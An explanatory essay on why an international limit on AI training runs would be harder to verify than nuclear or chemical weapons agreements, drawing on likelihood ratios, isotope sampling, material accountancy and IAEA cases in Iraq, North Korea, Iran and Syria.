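# Why AI training lacks the telltale traces that exposed nuclear and chemical weapons programs

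## What counts as evidence of a treaty violation

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have verified nuclear and chemical weapons agreements for decades, and physical residue has often settled the hard cases. A plant that enriches uranium for bombs sheds particles that a plant making ordinary reactor fuel does not. Nerve agents decay into compounds that few other activities leave behind. An inspector who finds either kind of residue learns what happened inside a building, which overhead photographs rarely show.

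Some researchers and officials now want limits on AI development, but violations of any such limit would be hard to prove. A treaty would most plausibly regulate training runs, the long calculations that produce AI models. A forbidden run would use the same chips, buildings and electricity as lawful computing, so an intelligence agency could find the site, photograph it every day for a year, and still not know what the machines inside were doing.

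### Training, inference and compute

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The software feeds the model a batch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for weeks or months over an enormous body of text. Developers often train a finished model further, for instance to make it better at programming, and that also counts as training because it changes the weights.

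Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. Unlike inference, training produces a new model, but both consist mostly of the same arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers.

The same equipment therefore does both training and inference. An AI chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), is a processor that does this arithmetic very fast. A data center is a building or campus that houses such chips, sometimes tens of thousands of them, along with their power supply, cooling and fast network. A workload is whatever task a set of chips is carrying out, such as training, inference or a weather simulation.

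Engineers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs have grown since. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a fair round number for a leading chip of 2023 after allowing for idle time. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 290,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 10,000 chips or a little over nine months on 1,000. A rule about compute therefore regulates a total, which a state can reach quickly with a big cluster or slowly with a small one. A developer could also use the same 10,000 chips for 29 days to answer customers' questions, which would take a comparable amount of arithmetic without training anything.

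### What an AI agreement might forbid

Wasil and colleagues divide the likely violations into unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. A data center would be unauthorized if it exceeded an agreed limit on computing capacity or networking, or was located where the agreement allows none. An unauthorized training run might exceed a FLOP threshold, lack a license, or use data or training methods that the agreement prohibits. The researchers also mention a much stricter arrangement, in which only a joint international project could carry out certain kinds of advanced development.

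The reference case throughout is a modest rule under which two rival states must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. An undeclared run above that line is a violation. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on defense and strategy, works through a version of this rule for the United States and China. In that version, national law requires AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A technical secretariat that both governments control compares those records with chip inventories and other monitoring. When something looks wrong, it asks for managed access, meaning an inspection with agreed limits on what the inspectors may see.

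A state could break such a rule in several ways. It could build a secret data center, use a known one for an unreported run, or report a run but understate its size. It could also split one run among several firms or countries so that each piece stays below the threshold. The article in War on the Rocks treats a hidden cluster as a problem of detection and a divided run as one of accounting and attribution. The difference matters because an investigator may see every site in a divided run and still fail to add up their compute. Better algorithms raise a separate difficulty, because a developer who needs less compute for the same result can build a very capable model without breaking the rule.

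This bargain is also weak, because declaration warns each side of what the other is doing but leaves both free to continue. According to War on the Rocks, declaration makes most sense when neither government can be sure that a temporary lead would last. A government that expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to give warning, whatever monitoring technology was available.

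### Where US-China talks stand

No such treaty exists, and nothing that Washington and Beijing had announced by early December 2026 comes close to one. On September 25 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

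There has been little progress since then. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the incident channel was still not operational and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

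Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement covers military use of AI and does not limit training.

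Other signs suggest a treaty is less likely. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In November, Washington tightened its curbs on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips, a move Beijing called economic coercion. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Researchers are further along than the diplomats. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries promise each other more, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its word.

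### Safeguards and arms control

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) separates two quite different practices that people often mix when they apply nuclear history to AI. One is the system of safeguards that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs to confirm that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they observe. They aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material in time for others to respond. A state that refuses or violates safeguards is in noncompliance.

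Arms control between rivals has no standard form. The parties negotiate a limit, such as a cap on missiles or a ban on tests, and a way to check it, and each then judges whether the other is complying. The checks can be very intrusive, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between Washington and Moscow, or entirely remote, as with the worldwide network of sensors that monitors for nuclear tests.

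The reference case resembles safeguards in that monitors would check whether the activity of commercial laboratories and cloud companies matches a declaration. It also resembles arms control, because the parties are the two strongest states in AI. This combination has little precedent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but the United States and China, as recognized nuclear-weapon states, accept them only as a voluntary offer. An AI agreement on the safeguards model would ask both to accept a kind of scrutiny that, in the nuclear field, they have mostly asked of others.

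Panda also cautions that the obstacles to nuclear verification have been more political than technological. This is a fair warning against expecting too much from any measuring device, but physical evidence still matters because it affects the politics. A government that can easily settle its doubts doesn't need to ask its rival for as much access.

### The argument in three premises

The case for thinking that AI will be harder to verify than nuclear or chemical weapons runs as follows.

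1. Making nuclear or chemical weapons leaves traces that innocent activity rarely leaves.
2. Training an AI model leaves no trace that lawful computing does not also leave.
3. Where such traces are missing, a cover story (a false innocent explanation for something outsiders can observe) is worth more to a cheating state, and an inspection is worth less to everyone else.

If these premises are all true, a state can disguise the training of a forbidden model as ordinary computing, but not bomb-making as a nuclear power program. Each premise can be disputed, though. Biological weapons already fit poorly with the claim that weapons production leaves telltale residue, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Nuclear and chemical investigators have had doubtful cases too.

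The claim that AI training lacks telltale traces could mean that satellite images would show no distinctive signs of it, or that even an inspector inside the building with access to the records would find none. The second claim seems wrong, because a developer ordinarily has code, logs and the finished weights. It is less clear whether these records would survive if the owner tried to destroy them, and whether inspectors could get access to them.

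If outside observation cannot settle what a site is for, inspections may even become more valuable, because they may be the only way to find out. Their value would then depend on how much an inspector could learn inside.

### Signatures and likelihood ratios

An observation is evidence of cheating if it is more likely when a state is cheating than when it is not. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the state is cheating, divided by its probability if the state is innocent. A ratio above 1 should raise suspicion, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged. A signature is an observable trace that has a high likelihood ratio for a forbidden activity. There is no natural cutoff for "high". A ratio in the hundreds clearly qualifies and a ratio near 1 clearly doesn't, but the cases in between are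 debatable.

The ratio combines with whatever suspicion an observer already had, by a rule known as Bayes' theorem. In its simplest form:

odds of cheating afterwards = odds of cheating before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose intelligence analysts think there is a 5% chance that a state is running a secret weapons program, which is odds of 1 to 19. Inspectors then take a swab and find a particle of highly enriched uranium. If the state is cheating, the chance of such a find is 0.5, since the state may have cleaned up or the inspectors may have swabbed the wrong wall. If it is innocent, the chance is 0.001, which covers contamination, a mislabeled sample and other honest accidents. The find is therefore 500 times as likely if the state is cheating. Multiplying the original odds by 500 gives about 26 to 1, so the probability of a secret program rises to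 about 96%.

Among 1,000 such situations, 50 involve cheating. The particle turns up in 25 of those and in about one of the other 950, so nearly all the situations where it is found involve cheating.

Now suppose the state has a plausible innocent explanation, that it bought secondhand equipment abroad which may have arrived contaminated. The analysts cannot tell whether this is true or a cover story. If it raises their estimate of the chance of finding a particle in an innocent state from 0.001 to 0.1, the ratio drops from 500 to 5, even though the laboratory result is the same. The particle still turns up in 25 guilty cases, but now also in 95 innocent ones, so the probability of guilt rises to only about 21%.

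A large power draw at a data center, by contrast, is weak evidence. The reference case starts with the same 5% suspicion, this time of an undeclared training run in a country with a big AI industry. Such a country will almost certainly have sites that draw a lot of power, whether it is cheating (probability 0.95) or not (0.90). The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so finding such a site raises suspicion from 5% to only about 5.3%.

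| Observation | Probability if cheating | Probability if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched particle | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | about 96% |
| Enriched particle with a plausible innocent explanation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 21% |
| Large power draw | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 1.06 | about 5.3% |
| No particle in the swab | 0.5 | 0.999 | about 0.5 | about 2.6% |
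| No large power draw | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | about 2.6% |

Weak clues add up slowly. It would take about 115 independent observations, each as weak as the power draw, to match one unexplained particle. Clues about a data center are usually not independent. A big electricity supply, a row of cooling units and a warm roof all reflect the same fact, that many chips are running inside.

The lower rows of the table show how suspicion changes when an expected trace is missing. A clean swab cuts suspicion roughly in half, and so does the absence of a large power draw. But almost every innocent state can produce a clean swab, while on these numbers only one in ten lacks a large power draw. An honest country with a large AI industry has big data centers, so it can't easily clear its name this way.

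The ratio also depends on the country. In one with almost no AI industry, the same power draw might have a probability of 0.02 if that country is complying with the treaty. The ratio would then be 47.5, and suspicion would rise from 5% to about 71%. A giant data center can therefore be strong evidence of a violation in some countries but nearly worthless as evidence in others. It is weakest as evidence in the United States and China, which is a problem for the reference case.

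Real analysts rarely have probabilities this tidy, and how much remaining doubt to accept is a political decision. The 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban depended partly on that decision. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a tremor could have an innocent explanation. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks notes that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

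### How long a trace lasts, how hard it is to remove, how close one must get

A trace with a high ratio is of little use if nobody can collect it. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give early and reliable warning, meaning that it is very likely to detect a violation before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Three other properties of a trace affect how early and reliable the warning is.

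Some traces last for years after the activity that made them, so inspectors can still find them after months of argument over access. But the heat from a training run dissipates soon after the chips stop, and a 29-day run could end before diplomats agreed on a date for an inspection.

Cleaning lowers the probability of finding a trace in a guilty state, whereas a cover story raises the probability of finding one in an innocent state. If scrubbing cut the chance of finding a particle in a guilty state from 0.5 to 0.05, and the chance in an innocent state were 0.001, a particle that did turn up would still be 50 times as likely in a guilty state as in an innocent one, which is strong evidence of a violation. But inspectors would find one far less often, and a clean swab would barely reassure them. How much cleaning helps a guilty state therefore depends on how completely it can remove the trace,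 how much money and effort that takes, and whether the cleaning itself leaves marks.

Whose permission an observer needs depends on how close it must get to the evidence. States can gather some evidence without the other side's consent through national technical means, such as satellites and other intelligence tools. Wasil and colleagues list five methods of this general kind for AI: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three more, inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, require the suspected state to admit inspectors. Two others, chips that report their location and chips that report their use, require an agreement about the hardware before anyone installs it. Evidence that can be collected only up close is therefore useful only if the suspected state has agreed to let observers in, and close access can also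 expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

### Finding a facility and knowing its use

Evidence that a facility exists doesn't show what its operators do there, but for some agreements it is enough. If a treaty caps the number of missile silos, a satellite photograph of a silo is direct evidence of what the treaty limits. A ban on data centers above a certain size would work in much the same way. AI hardware suits such a ban fairly well because it is bulky and expensive, uses a lot of power, and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

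The reference case requires more evidence, because it permits the data center and regulates what happens inside. Most of the remote methods that Wasil and colleagues describe help to locate hardware. For example, a surge in chip imports beyond what a country's declared facilities need suggests that it has an undeclared one. They note that even data center inspections would probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept some form of activity log. Without one, an inspector could count every rack and still not know whether last month's workload was a declared training run, an undeclared one or heavy chatbot use.

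The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work War on the Rocks draws on, use "distinguishability" for how easily outsiders can tell a technology's forbidden use from its civilian use, and "integration" for how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Fixed missile silos are easy to distinguish and have no civilian use. Biotechnology is hard to distinguish and is widespread in legitimate industry. A large cluster of AI chips falls between the two. It is a heavy industrial installation, nearly as hard to hide as a silo field, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

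## Nuclear programs: isotopes, dust and accounts

The same machines in an enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and the plant looks the same from the air either way, much as a cluster of AI chips does whatever it is used for. Inspectors can still often work out which the plant has made, because enrichment changes the uranium's mix of isotopes, and some of the enriched uranium ends up on the floor, in the ventilation ducts and on people's clothes.

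### Why enrichment marks uranium

Uranium atoms come in several weights, called isotopes, that behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs, but the much more common uranium-238 cannot. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and that share hardly varies between mines. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched.

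| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium, the leftovers of enrichment | about 0.25% | about 400 |
| Natural uranium | about 0.7% | about 138 |
| Reactor fuel, upper end | 5% | 19 |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 60% | 0.67 |
| Weapons-grade uranium | about 90% | 0.11 |

To change the ratio of uranium isotopes, a plant has to exploit a difference in weight of about 1%. Centrifuge operators turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it so fast that the heavier molecules drift toward the wall. Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators pass the gas through long chains of machines called cascades. Almost nothing else people do to uranium changes the ratio. Milling, dissolving or burning it has practically no effect, and radioactive decay is far too slow to matter.

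The right-hand column shows why a fuel plant makes other governments nervous. Natural uranium contains 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 5% removes about 119 of those 138 atoms. Enriching it further to 90% removes nearly all of the remaining 19, and the same machines can do it. A state with a large stock of lawful reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material.

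Some gas escapes whenever workers connect a pipe, change a cylinder or service a pump. It reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, many smaller than a thousandth of a millimeter. Each particle keeps the isotope ratio of the gas at the point where it leaked. A plant that has only made fuel enriched to 5% should contain depleted, natural and slightly enriched dust, but no dust enriched to 60%.

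### From a swab to a measurement

Environmental sampling means collecting dust, soil or swabs and analyzing them for traces of a forbidden process. The IAEA made it a routine tool in the mid-1990s. An inspector puts on clean gloves, wipes a surface with a square of cotton cloth about 10 centimeters across, and seals the cloth in a bag. The gloves are necessary because inspectors visit many nuclear sites and could carry dust from one to the next. The agency's laboratory near Vienna then sends coded samples to laboratories in several countries, whose analysts do not know where the cloth came from.

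Laboratories can dissolve a cloth and measure all its uranium together, but the average can hide a highly enriched particle. If a cloth holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one equally large particle at 90% uranium-235, the average is about 0.8%, barely above natural. Laboratories therefore also measure particles one at a time. In one method, technicians fix the dust in a plastic film and expose it to neutrons in a reactor. Atoms of uranium-235 split and leave tiny tracks in the plastic, so technicians can see which particles to pick out. In another, a beam of ions knocks atoms off each particle, and a magnet sorts them by weight so they can be counted. A particle a thousandth of a millimeter across holds roughly 10 billion uranium atoms. About 70 million of them are uranium-235 if the particle is natural, and about 9 billion if it is weapons-grade, so analysts are unlikely to confuse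 the two.

Inspectors' measurements are usually much less open to dispute than the explanations for them. Reuters reported in *IAEA*, published by Asharq Al-Awsat, that inspectors had found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7% at Fordow, an Iranian plant that was enriching to 60%. Enrichment can briefly overshoot when operators adjust a cascade, and Iran said it had not meant to go so high. The IAEA told its Board of Governors in 2023 that it had no further questions on the matter. A particle at 83.7% is strong evidence against a plant that claims to make reactor fuel, but much weaker evidence against one that openly enriches to 60%.

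### How plutonium carries a date

Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. This first produces plutonium-239, the isotope weapons designers want. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this plutonium turns into plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and makes a bomb harder to design. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7% plutonium-240, while plutonium from ordinary power-station fuel often contains more than 20%. The mix therefore indicates how long the fuel was in the reactor, and removing fuel early is an inefficient way to generate electricity.

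Another isotope, plutonium-241, supplies a clock. Half of it decays into americium-241 in a little over 14 years. When a reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from spent fuel it removes the americium too, so the clock starts again at zero. An analyst who measures R, the number of americium-241 atoms for each atom of plutonium-241, can estimate the time since separation:

years since separation ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + R)

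An americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year ago, 0.10 about two years, and 0.16 about three. The formula ignores the slow decay of the americium, which hardly matters over a few years. Blending is a bigger problem, because a mixture of old and new plutonium gives a date between the two separations, when no separation may have taken place.

### Material accountancy

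Swabs establish what kind of material has been in a place. To find out how much there is, and whether any has gone missing, inspectors use material accountancy, which compares the nuclear material a state should have with what they measure. The sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

If a plant began the year with 100 kg, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

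*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the records used in nuclear accounting. Operators list every item at a facility with its material, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA compares the list with its own measurements. Analysts also check both against open sources and information from other states. A forger would have to keep all of these consistent.

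The IAEA compares the amount of missing nuclear material with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium, which as solid metal would fill less than half a liter. A state could turn highly enriched uranium into a weapon fairly quickly, so the agency's guidelines call for checking such stocks every month, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

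Accountancy works best on things that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies. It is weaker in plants that handle powders and liquids. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The theft of one significant quantity would be hard to detect in the annual balance. Inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

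Krawec's counterpart for AI is a hardware inventory report, in which developers or data center operators would list their chips, servers and networking equipment. Inspectors can count chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. But the count would not reveal an unreported training run, because training leaves the same number of chips in the racks. Removing uranium from a plant, by contrast, leaves a shortfall, and running uranium through a centrifuge changes its isotopic mix.

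### Iraq's electromagnets

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear facilities and weapons-usable material. Iraq at first declared little beyond the material the IAEA already monitored, and presented its enrichment sites as ordinary industry. At those sites it was separating uranium isotopes with large electromagnets, which bend a beam of uranium-235 ions slightly more sharply than a beam of uranium-238 ions. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and abandoned it as wasteful, so few analysts were looking for it.

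Samples from Iraqi sites contained uranium whose isotope mix matched nothing Iraq had declared. But inspectors got their first leads from a defector, who described Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program, and from American satellites, which photographed large disc-shaped objects that turned out to be magnet parts. In late June 1991, inspectors chased a convoy carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In early July, Iraq admitted to the program and to work on other enrichment methods, and inspectors then oversaw the destruction of the equipment.

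IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, during the 1980s. They checked the declared material in the declared buildings and found it in order, while Iraqi scientists developed the magnets elsewhere on the same site. Accounting for declared material cannot detect material that was never declared. This failure led the agency to adopt environmental sampling and seek wider rights of access.

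### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in a 1990 experiment on damaged fuel rods that yielded about 90 grams. That is about 1% of a significant quantity, and such a small experiment was believable for a country with a new reactor.

The samples contradicted North Korea's account. The americium in the plutonium pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the isotope mix of the declared plutonium did not match the waste that the same operation should have left. North Korea had let inspectors take the samples, evidently not expecting such precise results.

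Intelligence mattered less at the start than it had in Iraq. American satellites had photographed the Yongbyon site for years, but inspectors went there to check the declaration North Korea had made after accepting safeguards. Satellite images became important later, when they pointed to two undeclared buildings that seemed to hold waste from reprocessing. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council in April.

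In this case, laboratory evidence came closest to exposing a violation without outside help. It showed that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Inspectors hoped to find out from the waste, but they never got to examine it.

### Iran's workshop and warehouse

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group drew attention to Iran's nuclear program by revealing a large enrichment plant at Natanz. It later named Kalaye Electric, a company with a workshop in Tehran. In early 2003 Iran acknowledged that Kalaye had made centrifuge parts but insisted that nobody had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material. It did not let inspectors take swabs until August, after it had substantially renovated the building. The inspectors still found particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested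 centrifuges at the workshop with uranium hexafluoride between 1999 and 2002.

The admitted tests could not account for the highly enriched particles. Iran said they had arrived on secondhand centrifuge parts from abroad. This was plausible because Iran had bought through the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and Pakistan had enriched uranium to weapons grade. In 2005 Pakistan let the IAEA examine some of its own components. The agency concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched contamination. It could not reach a definitive conclusion about all of the contamination, and singled out the low-enriched particles as unresolved.

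Isotopes disproved one Iranian statement and largely confirmed another. Without the Pakistani parts for comparison, the highly enriched particles would have remained evidence of a secret program far more advanced than the one inspectors had found. The Board still found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 because Iran had concealed so much else.

The second Iranian site was an open-air warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district. At the United Nations in September 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called it a secret atomic warehouse. Iran denied that the site had held nuclear material, and Iranian media described it as a carpet-cleaning works. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, report that Iran cleaned the site in 2018 and 2019, and that the IAEA used satellite images to trace containers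 moving in and out between 2010 and 2018.

Inspectors reached the Turquzabad warehouse in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, some of which still had the natural isotope ratio. Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of Tehran, reported that the IAEA also found uranium with altered isotopes, some of it enriched up to 19%, and had no assessment of its source. According to Albright and colleagues' summary of the IAEA's account, some of the equipment at the warehouse came from Varamin, a small pilot plant for converting uranium that Iran shut down in late 2003 or early 2004. Workers there had sorted their equipment into 13 containers by how contaminated it was and how much they needed it. If that is right, inspectors in 2019 found dust from work that had ended some 15 years earlier at another site.

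Iran tried to clean four such sites. The IAEA (2025) still found man-made uranium particles at three of them: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, where Iran had tested explosives. Sweeping and repainting had not removed the traces. At the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, Iran demolished the buildings and carted away the rubble, and Albright and colleagues write that inspectors who got there in June 2004 had nothing useful left to sample. But satellites had photographed the removal, and the pictures led the IAEA to ask for access.

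Iran eventually offered a different explanation in its reply to the IAEA's 2025 findings. It said its security services had found clues that sabotage or a "malicious act" had contaminated the locations. Sabotage is conceivable, since Israeli agents have operated in Iran, but a saboteur would have had to plant suitable dust at several sites, and the theory does not explain why Iran kept clearing them before inspectors came. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in June 2025 that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers. He said the agency had concluded that three of the locations were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. On June 12 the Board found Iran in noncompliance, and Israel began bombing the country the next day.

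Even here, some material remains unaccounted for. The IAEA traced some of the work to about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal from a Tehran laboratory. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency cannot determine whether Iran used up the metal, mixed it into declared stock or still has it.

### Syria's building in the desert

Israel bombed a large building near Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Syria said it had been a military site with no nuclear purpose, cleared away the wreckage and built a new building there. Photographs had drawn attention to the site long before inspectors visited. In April 2008 the United States published images, some from inside the building, that appeared to show a reactor similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon.

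Syria allowed the IAEA to visit the site once, in June 2008. The agency's samples contained a significant number of natural uranium particles that had been chemically processed, although Syria had declared no uranium there. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. Munitions that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, which has well under half the natural share of uranium-235. The agency considered Syria's explanation unlikely, given the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape.

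Natural uranium is weaker evidence than enriched uranium, because it can get into the ground in more ways. When the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, it also relied on the building's dimensions, the cooling system and the pictures. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council that June, without practical effect. In 2024, more than 15 years after the bombing and while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, inspectors took samples at three locations thought to be connected with the site. *UN watchdog finds uranium at alleged Syrian nuclear site from al-Assad era*, from the aggregator Briefly, reports that the samples from one of them contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles.

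### How much the isotopes added

These cases support only a narrower version of the claim that making nuclear weapons leaves telltale traces, because much of a bomb program is lawful when a state declares it. A 1957 CIA report judged that a country with large civilian reactors and processing plants would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons program. A 1963 US intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In 1967 a senior US official argued that intelligence could often find nuclear facilities from afar, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as one whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, though it has few uses outside its own field.

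The official's remark would fit an AI data center almost word for word. But an inspector inside a centrifuge hall, unlike one in a data center, can wipe a surface with a cotton cloth and learn what the hall was making years ago, even if the operators have destroyed every document.

A particle seldom proves a violation by itself. Iran argued in its reply to the IAEA that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit enrichment to 60%, and that the agency was monitoring its 60% stock. The treaty sets no maximum enrichment level. Dust at 60% is expected in a plant that has declared enrichment to that level, but dust at 20% in a workshop that has declared no uranium contradicts the declaration. Inspectors were comparing traces with declarations, so they would have had much less to contradict if a state had not agreed to declare anything.

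Inspectors took samples at sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria after defectors, opposition groups, satellites and foreign intelligence services had identified them. Western intelligence also found Iran's Fordow plant while Iran was building it in secret, and Iran placed it under safeguards after its public exposure in 2009. North Korea is the exception, because inspectors were already on site there to check a declaration.

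A tip and a swab sample are stronger evidence together than either is alone. In a hypothetical case, a defector's story raises suspicion of a site from 5% to 50% and leads inspectors to swab a wall they would otherwise have ignored. If they find a particle that is 50 times as likely in a guilty state as in an innocent one, suspicion rises to about 98%. Without the tip, the same particle would raise it from 5% to about 72%.

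Tips also come from people with motives. Israel and the United States had reasons to accuse Iran and Syria, and Iranian exiles had their own reasons to accuse Iran. Photographs and purchases can also mislead honest analysts. In 2002, American officials wrongly took aluminum tubes for Iraqi centrifuge parts. A laboratory that does not know which country a cloth came from has no such motive to favor one result, and several laboratories can repeat the test. Isotope evidence can also support the accused, as it partly did for Iran in 2005. That makes an accusation based on isotopes harder to dismiss as propaganda.

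The record makes sampling look better than it is, because nobody can count the programs that escaped notice. Libya bought centrifuges from the same network as Iran, and the IAEA learned the extent of its program only when Libya gave it up in December 2003. Sampling is very good at confirming or refuting a suspicion about a particular site, but much less useful for finding the site in the first place.

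### Counting neutrons through a canister

Radiation measurements have also helped inspectors tell a permitted weapon from a forbidden one. The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. It allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union was deploying at some former SS-20 bases. Both traveled in closed launch canisters, and part of the SS-25 closely resembled part of the SS-20, so American inspectors worried that a canister labeled SS-25 might hold a banned missile.

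Opening the missile canisters would have exposed Soviet design secrets, so the two governments agreed to measure neutrons from outside. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the canister wall, and the SS-20 carried three warheads while the SS-25 carried one. Inspectors placed detectors at agreed points and compared the counts with reference readings that the two sides had taken together in 1989 from known missiles of each type. The neutron patterns differed enough to tell the two missiles apart. Neutron counts also revealed less about a warhead than a detailed gamma-ray spectrum would have.

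Inspectors could not make this measurement from a satellite. They needed considerable cooperation, including access to a genuine example of each missile. Once Moscow agreed to that, they could rely on a physical difference between the missiles that Moscow could not easily disguise without changing the weapon. Monitors of AI would need to find a difference between declared and forbidden workloads that is equally hard to disguise.

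### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran is now a test of nuclear accounting without access for inspectors. Before the war of June 2025, IAEA staff inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency withdrew its inspectors that month for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

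The last good figures are therefore for June 13, 2025, and appear in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency estimated that Iran had 9,040.5 kg of uranium as hexafluoride gas, the form that centrifuges use, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% stock and estimated the rest from operating records. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* likewise reports that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

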